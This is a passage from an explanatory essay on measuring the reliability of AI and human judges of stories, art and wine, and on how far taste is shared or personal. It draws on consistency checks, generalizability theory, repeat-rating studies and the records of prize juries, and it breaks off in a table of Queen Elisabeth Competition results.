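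That is a statement about possible judges, and real ones might do better. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on finance questions with known answers. They repeated each question in altered forms, such as with the options reordered or the wording changed, and measured how steady the answers were. The models were wrong about 34% of the time when their answers were unsteady, compared with about 6% when they were steady. But steady answers were so common that they still accounted for 60% of all the errors, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. These figures also depend on the models' overall accuracy, which was more than 90%. Nobody knows how accurate a judge of short stories is overall, so nobody can say how likely its steady verdicts are to be right.

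### The assumptions behind the bound

The f/2 bound assumes that each case has one right verdict and that the change between the two presentations is irrelevant. Either assumption can fail for works of art.

Swapping the order of two stories seems as harmless as any change could be. Changing a story's date is less harmless, because a story written in 1890 may be more original than the same story written today. Rewording a poem makes it a different poem, whereas a finance question can be reworded without changing the right answer.

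The bound requires one right verdict, but when the test involves a single judge, that verdict only has to be right by the judge's own standards. Even on Kölbel's view, Ana can be wrong by her own standards, and she makes that kind of error if her verdict depends on which story she read first. The bound requires a shared standard when it is applied to disagreements between judges.

Near-ties make a judge's consistency hard to interpret in practice. If two stories are equally good, neither verdict is wrong, and a judge that picks whichever comes first in both orders may just be breaking the tie. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested how much this matters with six small AI judges, using school texts that teachers had compared for readability and student essays with human scores. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and their flips clustered on pairs that people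 had placed close together. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the readability pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the rankings built from their verdicts correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69 respectively.

If every pair had a right answer, the f/2 bound implies that at least 39% of Gemma's individual verdicts were wrong. The ranking was still good because when Gemma's verdict changed with the order of the texts, it had nearly always chosen whichever text came first. Those verdicts cancelled out and left a tie, so the ranking was determined by Gemma's more consistent verdicts on the easier pairs. The bound applies only to individual verdicts, and a ranking built from thousands of them can be much more accurate.

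Across the twelve combinations of judge and text collection, overall consistency correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.56, too weak to be conclusive with so few points. Consistency on pairs that people had placed far apart correlated with accuracy at 0.90. This was the most informative consistency test Brocai and Becker found, but they used human ratings to identify those pairs, so the test requires some prior knowledge of the correct ranking.

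### Consistency checks on unknown answers

The simplest consistency checks repeat a question or swap the order of the options. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalized the idea to systems whose answers people can't verify. Each check uses questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, a forecast of the 100-metre world record in 2032 can't be slower than the forecast for 2028. If a model breaks the rule, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

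Their clearest case is chess, where the program Leela plays far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and castling isn't possible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. But doing so moved Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of 200,000 random positions. The researchers also had GPT-4 forecast events and their opposites. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but on 10.9% of questions the total was off by more than 20 points. When GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions about 1,560 suspects, it refused bail in 78 cases where it would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record.

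The bail check is the most useful example for judging stories, because it tests whether a judgment changes in the right direction rather than whether it stays the same. Planting a flaw in a story is a similar test. The framework assumes, however, that a right answer exists even if nobody knows it. That assumption is uncontroversial for a chess position, but Hume and Kölbel disagree about whether it holds for a poem. Fluri and colleagues also say that passing their checks doesn't show that a model has no faults.

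Prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut those violations from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its answers to paraphrased questions became slightly less consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more consistent models also forecast better, using events whose outcomes were known by the time of the study. It measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's contradictory forecasts. Models with fewer contradictions tended to forecast better, but the strength of the relationship depended heavily on the check. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between contradictions and forecasting error was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions built from news articles. For the check on opposites, it was 0.60 on the first set and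 −0.36 on the second.

The researchers then built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it was built to pass, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster can also pass several checks by answering 50% to every question. So consistency may help rank judges that nobody has tuned for it, but it may stop helping once developers start optimizing for it.

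Judges that compare works in pairs face another check. If a judge prefers story A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits all three verdicts. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use an old statistic that counts these circular triads:

coefficient of consistency = 1 − circular triads / largest possible number

Five stories form ten triads, of which at most five can be circular, so a judge with one circular triad scores 0.8. This score doesn't measure stability between runs. A judge could avoid circular triads while ranking the stories randomly on each run, or repeat the same circular verdicts every time. When the researchers had three models rank homeless households and emergency patients by priority, the model with the fewest circular triads did not have the most stable rankings. They note that neither measure can detect a perfectly consistent bias. Like flips,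 circular triads are more common among works of similar quality, as *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found with GPT-4-Turbo.

Disagreement between judges also limits how accurate they can be. If two judges give different pass-or-fail verdicts on 30 of 100 stories, they can't both be more than 85% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of limit to build an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks whether the judges could all meet it and still agree and disagree as they did. If they couldn't, at least one judge is below the minimum. The alarm has no false positives, but it doesn't go off when all the judges make the same mistake.

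### Averaging over judges

When single judges are unreliable, the usual remedy is to average several. If their errors are unrelated, averaging k judges leaves the true-score variance alone and divides the error variance by k. That gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910:

reliability of k judges = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one judge. A single reviewer's reliability is 0.34, and it takes about eight reviewers to reach 0.8. The last column shows how the ceiling rises for an AI judge with a reliability of 0.95.

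| Human reviewers averaged | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation with the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The formula assumes that the judges are interchangeable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies it to five AI judges from different companies, calls the assumption approximate, and treats the result as an upper bound.

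If judges' errors were independent, agreement could prove much more than the f/2 bound allows. This is the best theoretical case for replacing an answer key with agreement. Suppose three equally accurate judges give pass-or-fail verdicts, and each pair agrees on 68% of stories. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so each judge is right 80% of the time. An accuracy of 20% fits equally well, so we also have to assume that the judges beat chance. With three judges, the three rates of agreement are enough to work out the accuracies even when they differ. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, give efficient methods for larger groups. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used agreement and logical constraints to estimate accuracies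 to within a few percent on four real data sets.

AI judges don't appear to make independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a language task: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The errors of two models correlated at 0.39 on average, and a standard formula converts that into a number of independent votes:

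effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation of errors)

For nine judges this gives about 2.2. Adding more similar judges could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for any panel with positively correlated errors. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority of independent judges with the same individual records would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

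The formulas for Spearman–Brown reliability and effective votes have the same denominator but use different correlations in it. Spearman–Brown uses the correlation between judges' scores and treats all of it as signal, so the panel's estimated reliability rises with the correlation. The effective-votes formula uses the correlation between their errors, and a higher value means the panel is worth fewer independent votes. Kohli could separate correlated errors from overall agreement because there was an answer key. Stories have no answer key, so a correlation of 0.39 between two AI judges might come from quality they both recognize or from a preference for ornate prose that both acquired in training, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the same reliability in either case.

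### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory puts everything that varies between replications into a single error term, so it doesn't separate sources of variation such as a different judge or a different day. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, splits the variance among these sources. Researchers have several judges score the same works on several occasions, then estimate how much of the variation comes from each source and from their combinations.

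Suppose such a study of story scores finds these variances:

- 0.4 between works, which is what judges agree on
- 0.2 between judges, which is severity
- 0.5 for particular judges liking particular works
- 0.1 between one judge's scores for the same work on different occasions

One judge's scores will look very reliable on a retest. The 0.4 and the 0.5 both come back, so the retest reliability is 0.9. If the scores are supposed to hold for other judges too, the 0.5 becomes error and the figure is 0.4. The study also shows how to spend a budget of ten readings per story:

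| Design | Reliability for ranking works | Reliability for applying a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one reading | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| One judge, ten readings | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Ten judges, one reading each | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The values in the pass-mark column are lower because severity counts as error there. Running one model ten times, though cheap and convenient, improves reliability very little here.

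A similar limit applies to benchmarks that rank AI models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding questions to a benchmark doesn't reduce the effect of a judge's bias toward a particular model, and that only adding judges does. It had every judge score everything three times, because a single run can't separate stable reactions to particular answers from noise. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies the same idea to essays by having every judge score every essay more than once.

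Whether the 0.5 is error depends on what the scores are for. An editor choosing stories for a wide readership would want to average it away. But if Kölbel is right about taste, the 0.5 also contains each judge's legitimate preferences, and averaging removes them along with the mistakes. Conversely, the 0.4 can include error, because a bias that every judge in the study shares is counted as a difference between works. Adding more judges of the same kind makes the 0.4 look more secure without removing that bias.

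### Three misleading statistics

Some reliability statistics need neither repeated scoring nor an answer key, so they are tempting to people who deploy AI judges. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines three of them. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points, and knew which points each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked the answers and returned usable output for 180 of them. It got 4.7% of those verdicts wrong, nearly always by crediting points that weren't there.

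The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, measures internal consistency. It is high when answers that satisfy one point on a checklist tend to satisfy the others. In this case it mostly reflected the set of answers. The judge's verdicts gave 0.522 and the correct verdicts gave 0.523, so the middling value doesn't show that the judge was mediocre. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers more varied in quality.

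The other two statistics look like estimates of how often a pass-or-fail decision is correct. The dependability index compares how far answers' true scores lie from the pass mark with how far their observed scores do, using squared distances, so it isn't a probability of being right. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is a probability, but it treats the ten points as a sample from a larger set that the checklist might have used, and counts the luck of that sample as error. Zhu calculated both for the judge and for a perfect scorer, meaning the correct verdicts themselves:

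| Points needed to pass | Judge's actual accuracy | Dependability index: judge | Dependability index: perfect scorer | Livingston–Lewis: judge | Livingston–Lewis: perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

A perfect scorer is always right, so a statistic that gives it 0.54 doesn't measure accuracy. In several rows, the perfect scorer even scores worse on this statistic than the judge that makes mistakes.

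The experiment covers one judge and artificial answers to only 13 usable questions, so its numbers won't carry over to other tests, but the argument doesn't depend on them. If one judge with one prompt produces all the verdicts, nothing about the judge varies, so no calculation can separate the judge's effect on the verdicts from that of the works. Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge needs either known answers or deliberate variation in the scoring, such as reworded instructions. Rerunning the same prompt isn't enough, because it measures only the randomness of sampling.

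For stories and pictures, researchers can only vary the wording, the order or the judge and measure how much the scores change. They should also report how much scores differ between works. These measurements can establish a minimum amount of error, but they cannot distinguish quality from a preference that every available judge shares and no rewording changes.

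## Repeat-rating studies: how much of taste is shared

Researchers have also measured how much people's scores change when they judge the same thing twice. Some of the best-known evidence comes from wine. According to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*, Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics who owned a California winery, began to wonder why a wine could win gold at one competition and fail at others. He persuaded the chief judge of the California State Fair's wine competition to let him study how consistent its judges were.

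Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, reported results from 2005 to 2008. Each year, between 65 and 70 expert judges worked in panels of four. Each panel tasted 30 wines that included triplicates (three glasses from the same bottle). About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within one medal group, while another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

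Staying within one medal group is a strict test, because a judge who gives 89 and then 90 may cross the line between two medals. But the three glasses came in the same flight and the judges tasted blind, so neither a change of mood between days nor the wine's label can explain a jump from bronze to gold. The remaining explanations are tired palates, the influence of the previous glass and random noise.

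Hodgson also found that only about half of the panels based their awards solely on wine quality. "Quality" here can only mean consistent differences between wines in the panel's own scores.

Ashton's 2012 article on experienced wine judges calls test-retest reliability "reliability" and inter-rater reliability "consensus". The triplicates measured reliability. Hodgson (2009) measured consensus in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, using 2,440 wines that had each entered more than three competitions. Of these, 47% won a gold medal, but 84% of the gold medallists won nothing at another competition. Winning gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning it at another. Chance alone could produce a figure close to 47%. If four competitions each gave gold to a random 15% of entries, 48% of wines would win at least one.

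Later studies are somewhat more favorable to the judges. *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (Bodington, 2017) examined four tastings and found that judges rated identical wines more alike than chance would predict. About a third came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two-thirds within two ranks. *Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) analysed 54 judges' scores for 2,811 wines at a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly, but about 10% of judges were indistinguishable from people scoring at random. That analysis appears to compare judges with each other, so a judge with consistent but unusual taste could also look random.

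### Separating personal taste from noise

Consensus may be low because people share a taste but rate inconsistently, or because each person has a stable taste of their own. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp introduced a way to measure these separately, using ratings of facial attractiveness. Each person rates every face twice, in separate sessions. Generalizability theory then separates shared taste (item variance) and personal taste (judge-by-item variance) from each other and from severity (judge variance) and noise.

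Hönekopp's beholder index is the personal share of stable preference. It has a narrow and a broad version. The narrow one leaves out judge variance:

narrow index = judge-by-item variance / (judge-by-item variance + item variance)

Leaving it out treats a low average as a harsh use of the scale. But, as Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, point out, a listener who rates every recording two points below the average may really enjoy them less. The broad index assumes the difference is real and counts it as personal taste:

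broad index = (judge-by-item variance + judge variance) / (judge-by-item variance + judge variance + item variance)

Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Warm, lively, rough?*, suspect that the right value usually lies between the two.

The imaginary story scores used earlier to explain generalizability theory had a variance of 0.4 between works, 0.5 from particular judges liking particular works, 0.2 between judges and 0.1 from noise. The narrow index is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 0.56. The broad index is (0.5 + 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.4), or 0.64. Noise doesn't enter either formula, so an index of 0.56 doesn't mean that 56% of all the variation in scores is personal taste.

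Without a second session, the 0.5 and the 0.1 would be a single lump of 0.6, with no way to divide it. Correlations show why this matters. Two people's ratings correlate only because of shared taste, while one person's ratings from two sessions correlate because of shared and personal taste together. Dividing one correlation by the other therefore gives the shared fraction, and the rest is personal:

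narrow index ≈ 1 − (correlation between two people / correlation between one person's two sessions)

Suppose two people's ratings of a set of pictures typically correlate at only 0.20:

| Correlation between people | Correlation of a person with themselves | Personal share of stable taste |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 75% |

In the top row, everyone has the same taste but reports it unreliably, so averaging enough people would recover it. In the bottom row, most of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. On Kölbel's account of faultless disagreement, they could all be right by their own standards. A study that reports only the 0.20 can't distinguish these cases.

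Even with a retest, the index counts every stable difference as taste, including a prejudice that someone brings to both sessions.

### Faces, paintings and voices

Hönekopp found that shared and personal taste contributed about equally to ratings of facial attractiveness. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) used the same method to compare faces with abstract art in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. Ninety-five women, mostly psychology students, rated 100 male faces and 100 little-known abstract artworks twice, a week apart, on a seven-point scale. Half of the women rated by their own taste. For the artworks, this group's judge-by-item variance was 1.34 and the item variance was 0.46, which gives a narrow index of 0.74. For the faces, the variances were 0.68 and 1.18, and the index was 0.36.

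The second session let the researchers separate noise from personal taste. For faces, noise had a variance of 0.48, and counting it as personal taste would have made the ratings look 50% personal instead of 36%.

Bruder and colleagues applied the method to voices. They recorded 22 trained singers performing three melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and speaking the words as if to an adult and to an infant. Sixty-two listeners rated the 330 recordings from 1 to 9 in two sessions, preferably a week apart. The average correlation between a listener's two sessions was 0.49, compared with 0.71 for the artworks and 0.80 for the faces. Individual listeners' correlations ranged from −0.13, which means no consistency, to 0.78.

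| What people rated | Source | Narrow index | Broad index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Leder and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Abstract artworks | Leder and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Speech to infants | Bruder and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Lullabies | Bruder and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Opera | Bruder and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Pop songs | Bruder and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Speech to adults | Bruder and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.90 |

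The two versions of the index differ much more for voices than for pictures. For lullabies, the gap implies that the variance in listeners' average ratings was about twice that of shared and personal preferences combined. Someone who gives every aria a 2 may well dislike opera, which is a matter of taste, but those ratings don't help to choose between singers. The narrow index therefore suits a judge that only ranks works.

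Like the ICC, these percentages depend on how much the rated items vary. Removing enough of the most and least attractive faces to halve the item variance would raise the narrow index for faces from 0.36 to 0.53, even if nobody's taste changed. Leder and colleagues picked their pictures to vary in appeal for this reason. They gave no margins of error because the usual methods work badly for variance components, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

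The women in the other half of the experiment had to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as people in general would, which is closer to what users usually ask of an AI judge. This instruction reduced the narrow index from 0.36 to 0.27 for faces, but only from 0.74 to 0.68 for artworks. People disagreed about which abstract art is popular almost as much as they disagreed about which they liked, so asking a human judge for an impartial verdict may not remove much personal taste.

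### Why averages look so reliable

Many studies of attractiveness report much higher agreement than this, often because they use Cronbach's alpha, which, applied to raters, measures how reliable the group's average is. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) explain in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* that alpha rises with the number of raters even if they agree no better. In the study by Leder and colleagues, alpha was 0.92 for the artworks, although two people's ratings typically correlated at only about 0.2. The Spearman–Brown formula accounts for the difference. With about 47 raters in each group, a correlation of 0.20 between individuals gives the group's average a reliability of 0.92.

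Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Another 47 similar students would probably produce much the same average ratings, but those averages would be poor predictors of what any one student likes. An AI judge that predicted the average rating of every artwork exactly would have an expected correlation of only about 0.45 with one person's ratings, the square root of the 0.20 correlation between individuals. For faces, where individuals correlate at about 0.50, the figure would be 0.71. A judge that also predicted each person's stable preferences could reach about 0.84 for the artworks, the square root of their retest correlation.

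### Do experts share more taste?

If some people perceive art better than others, as Hume thought, those people should also agree with each other more. Specker and colleagues tested this with 50 art history students and 50 psychology students, who rated abstract works by Kandinsky, Miró and Fritz Winter twice on 14 scales. For whole artworks, people agreed on whether a picture was warm or cold, heavy or light, and happy or sad, but not on the other 11 scales. Agreement was especially low on whether they liked the picture. Training in art history made no significant difference.

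That is weak evidence against Hume, because the study used only three pictures and students aren't his true judges. Results for music also point the other way. In the voice study, listeners with more musical experience agreed more with the rest of the group about singing, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.40 depending on the style, but there was no such relationship for speech. Bruder and colleagues suggest that people who know opera share ideas about what makes a good performance. Those ideas might come from hearing more in the music or from learning the same conventions, and agreement alone can't show which.

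### What personal taste consists of

Two people can disagree because one cares more about a quality that both value, or because they value opposite things. The beholder index doesn't distinguish these two cases. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, compared the two explanations using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. He built models that learn a person's taste from a few ratings, then tested them on that person's other ratings. One model let people differ only in how much weight they gave each shared dimension of taste. Another also let them prefer opposite ends of a dimension.

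The simpler model was enough for faces, where people mostly differed in emphasis. For one collection of artworks, predictions improved when the model allowed some people's preferences to run in the opposite direction from others'. Raters differed most in how much they preferred abstract to figurative art, and 28% of them leaned the opposite way from the population. When choosing between abstract and figurative art, an AI judge trained on average ratings would favour the kind those people like less.

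Personalization helped a lot with this collection. An artwork's average rating correlated at 0.44 with an individual's own rating of it, and a model given 100 of that person's ratings reached 0.58. But when 129 students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the same artworks, personalizing the model raised its correlation by only about 0.035, compared with 0.14 for the original raters. Higashi could not tell whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale was responsible for the difference. An estimate of how much taste is personal may therefore not apply beyond the group of raters it came from.

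### AI systems that predict one person's taste

If much of taste is personal, an AI judge could aim to predict one person's ratings instead of the average. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, tried this with 30 people in their twenties, who each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5. In an interview, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked each person 35 questions about what they liked, then proposed features of photographs that might matter to them. A second language model scored how well each feature fitted each photograph. The final prediction combined these scores with the output of an image-recognition network trained on the person's ratings.

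On 45 photographs held back for testing, the system's predictions were off by an average of 0.549 points. Without the interview, the average error rose by only 0.003 points, to 0.552. The image network alone was off by 0.561. Most of the AI predictors were more accurate than the average rating of the other 29 participants, which shows that some personal taste is predictable.

The participants rated the 45 photographs again more than two weeks later. On average, their ratings had changed by more than the system's error. Abe and colleagues suggest that an AI system may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self does.

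The comparison favours the system, however. Suppose a person has a stable opinion of each photograph and each session adds random noise. The difference between the two sessions contains noise from both, while the system's error contains noise only from the session it was predicting. If the noise is normally distributed and equally large in both sessions, a system that predicted the stable opinion exactly would have an average error about 71% as large as the average change between sessions. A system can therefore beat the retest while being wrong about part of a person's taste. Beating it shows that the system's errors are small compared with the person's own variability, but not that the system knows the person's taste better than the person does.

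Participants also tried to predict each other's ratings after seeing 255 of the other person's ratings and a summary of the interview. They did worse than every AI system. Abe and colleagues conclude that people's errors leaned towards their own taste, because the errors correlated with the gap between the predictor's rating and the target's. But the researchers calculated both quantities by subtracting the target's rating, which tends to make them correlate even if predictors ignore their own taste. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that people project their preferences onto others, though they may well do so.

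Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, studied a case closer to professional judgment. Experts gave about 3,000 scores to some 300 AI-generated product ideas, on six criteria such as innovativeness and market size. Agreement between the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from −0.28 to 0.48 and was often close to zero. The researchers then gave language models up to nine scored examples and asked them to predict an expert's score for a new idea. An "aggregate" judge saw examples scored by other experts, while a "personalized" judge saw examples scored by the expert whose score it had to predict.

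The personalized judges agreed more closely with their expert on most criteria. With GPT-5 mini, personalization raised alpha from 0.19 to 0.40 for whether an idea met a real need and from 0.05 to 0.26 for market size. It made no difference for innovativeness and lowered alpha for competitive advantage from −0.03 to −0.12.

Some of the improvement may come from learning how severe an expert is. In one example, about software for medical records, both judges described the idea as a plausible extension of existing uses, but the personalized judge gave it a 2 for innovativeness, as the expert had, while the aggregate judge gave it a 4. A better test is whether a judge picks out the ideas that an expert scored above that expert's own median, since severity doesn't affect this. Personalized judges did better on this test for five of the six criteria, which suggests they had learned something about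 each expert's preferences.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that the experts were consistent with themselves although they disagreed with each other. They base this partly on the finding that experts agreed more on which ideas were above average than on exact scores. They measured agreement on above-average ideas by dividing the number that both experts picked by the number that at least one picked. But two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about 0.33, and some of the reported values are between 0.33 and 0.43.

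The success of personalization is better evidence that the experts have different standards. If their scores were only noise around a shared standard, an expert's own past scores would be no more useful than anyone else's for predicting that expert's judgments. But no expert scored the same idea twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was stable. It also can't show why a personalized judge matches its expert poorly on competitive advantage. The model may have failed to learn that expert's standard, or the expert may not have applied a consistent one. Having each expert rescore a few dozen ideas some weeks later would help distinguish these explanations.

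## The record of prize juries and expert panels

Literary juries have judged quality for more than a century, but they have left little data on their reliability. Jurors usually discuss the books together and announce one decision. They seldom publish individual scores, and no second jury reads the same books, so researchers can rarely calculate how much the jurors agreed or whether another panel would have picked the same winner. The remaining evidence is jurors' own accounts and the later reputations of the works they chose. A few music and sports contests keep better records.

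### How a Booker jury decides

Sameer Rahim was one of five judges of the 2020 Booker Prize, a British prize for novels in English. He describes in Prospect, the magazine where he worked, reading 162 books in a few months, about one a day. The judges met monthly and cut the field to 13 and then six before choosing a winner.

Rahim noticed that his standard could shift. After ten or so bad novels in a row, he had to resist overrating one that was quite good, and he felt able to compare the books fairly only once he had read them all. A retest in the same reading order would not reveal this error, because the same bad novels would come first again.

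The other judges corrected some of his mistakes. He usually realized he had been too forgiving after a few sharp comments, or just an embarrassed silence. This probably improves the verdict, but the judges' opinions are no longer independent, so unanimity after a meeting is weaker evidence than the same agreement beforehand. An embarrassed silence could also make a judge give up a correct opinion.

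The winner, Douglas Stuart's *Shuggie Bain*, was the last of the 162 books that Rahim read. He was tired of fiction by then and would have been relieved to dismiss it, but he read it three times and found more in it each time. Another judge had marked the same early passage he had underlined. The book's place in the reading order can't easily explain an opinion that survived two more readings, but a tired judge who underrates a novel the first time may never reread it.

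Rahim also lists what he looked for, including mastery of form and a text that rewards close reading. He says his most important criterion was an instinctive sense that a phrase or plot turn is right, and that this is also the hardest to discuss. So even a candid account leaves out much of what decides a prize.

### Contests with published scores

When organisers release each juror's scores, researchers can look for biases that a joint verdict hides. In *Jury-Contestant Bipartite Competition Network*, Jeon and Park (2016) analysed the 2015 International Chopin Piano Competition, whose scoring caused public controversy. They found no significant overall bias related to the contestants' race, but a single uncharacteristic score badly distorted their analysis of how jurors and contestants grouped together.

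Close agreement on a panel does not always mean that its marks are fair, as figure skating shows. *Taste or Strategy?* (2026) examined whether judges favour skaters from their own country and mark down those skaters' rivals. In the second part of a competition, judges agreed more closely on late starters' component marks, which cover the less technical side of a performance. The standard deviation within the panel fell by 16% from the first fifth of the field to the last. But some judges also had the most reason to be unfair late in the starting order, and that was where their penalties grew most for rivals who skated after a judge's compatriot who was still in contention.

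Other contests have produced larger figures that are harder to interpret. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites research on 510 judges' scores at top dressage events, where factors outside the judging criteria explained 44% of the variation. These factors included nationality, starting order and the riders' world ranking. Since highly ranked riders are presumably better, some of that 44% must reflect real ability.

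### Do prize-winning works last?

When jurors' individual scores are unavailable, researchers can compare a jury's choice with the work's later reputation, a version of Hume's test of time. *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (Ginsburgh, 2003) did this for films released between 1950 and 1980, using three lists of the best films published in the late 1990s. Of 31 films that won the Oscar for best picture, 20 were on at least one list, but only about a quarter were on all three. The Golden Globes did worse, with 45 of their 65 winners on none of the lists.

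In *Nominees, winners, and losers*, Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013) extended the comparison to 66 Oscar ceremonies and 15 lists. The winners appeared on an average of 3.9 lists, while the eligible film on the most lists each year appeared on an average of 8.1. In 1959, for example, the Academy gave best picture to *Gigi*, which is on one list, and did not nominate *Vertigo* for the award, though it is on all 15.

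Ginsburgh and Weyers conclude that winners are often no better than the other nominees, and suggest that juries name five works without ranking them. But their test is a hard one, because it compares each winner with the best of several nominees. In 35 of the 66 years, the Oscar went to the nominee on the most lists, or to one tied for the most. Choosing at random among five nominees would do this about 13 times, plus a few more because of ties. The Academy's voters missed many great films, but they did much better than chance at choosing among their nominees.

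The Booker Prize results have the same problem. Ginsburgh counted how many editions of each winning and shortlisted novel appeared 11 to 20 years after the prize, assuming that by then people bought the book for its quality. In eight of the 13 years from 1969 to 1981, at least one shortlisted novel had more editions than the winner, and the winner had the most editions in only three. Ginsburgh and Weyers take this to mean that, if anything, shortlisted novels do slightly better than winners.

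Their own figures lead to a different conclusion when each winner is compared with the average shortlisted novel instead of the best one. The 14 winners (there were two in 1974) averaged 4.1 later editions, while the 55 other shortlisted novels averaged 2.7. Twelve of the 14 winners had more editions than the average of the books they beat. With so few winners, luck could explain part of that gap, and the number of editions is a crude measure of readership.

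A more basic objection is that prizes help to create the reputations that researchers use to test them. A reader may buy a novel 15 years after it won the Booker because the cover mentions the prize, so the winners' extra editions don't prove that the juries chose well. This objection doesn't explain away the apparent failures, though. *Gigi* had the publicity of an Oscar, and critics still left it off nearly every list.

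Public Books' *Who Cares about Literary Prizes?* (2019) shows how strongly prizes correlate with later attention. For each of 439 novels published since 2000, it counts readers' ratings on Goodreads, scholarly articles mainly about the book, and university syllabi that include it.

| Prize record | Median Goodreads ratings | Median scholarly articles | Median syllabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not nominated | about 48,500 | 0 | 0 |
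| Nominated | about 56,000 | 17 | 3.5 |
| Won | about 98,500 | 23 | 15 |

These figures don't show how much of the attention the prizes caused. About a third of the novels came from bestseller lists, and scholars rarely write about bestsellers, so the first row partly reflects a difference in genre. Even among similar novels, a book might both win a prize and get taught because it is good. To separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of quality, researchers need cases where the verdict varied for reasons unrelated to the work itself.

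### A random draw at the Queen Elisabeth Competition

A piano competition in Brussels supplied such a change by accident. In the final of the Queen Elisabeth Competition, twelve pianists play over six evenings, two per evening, in an order that the organisers draw by lot before the first round. The order should therefore have nothing to do with the ranking. But Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that early players were less likely to finish near the top. Ginsburgh and Weyers give the counts for eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991, with 22 pianists for each evening:

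| Final rank | Evening 1 | Evening 2 | Evening 3 | Evening 4 | Evening 5 | Evening 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
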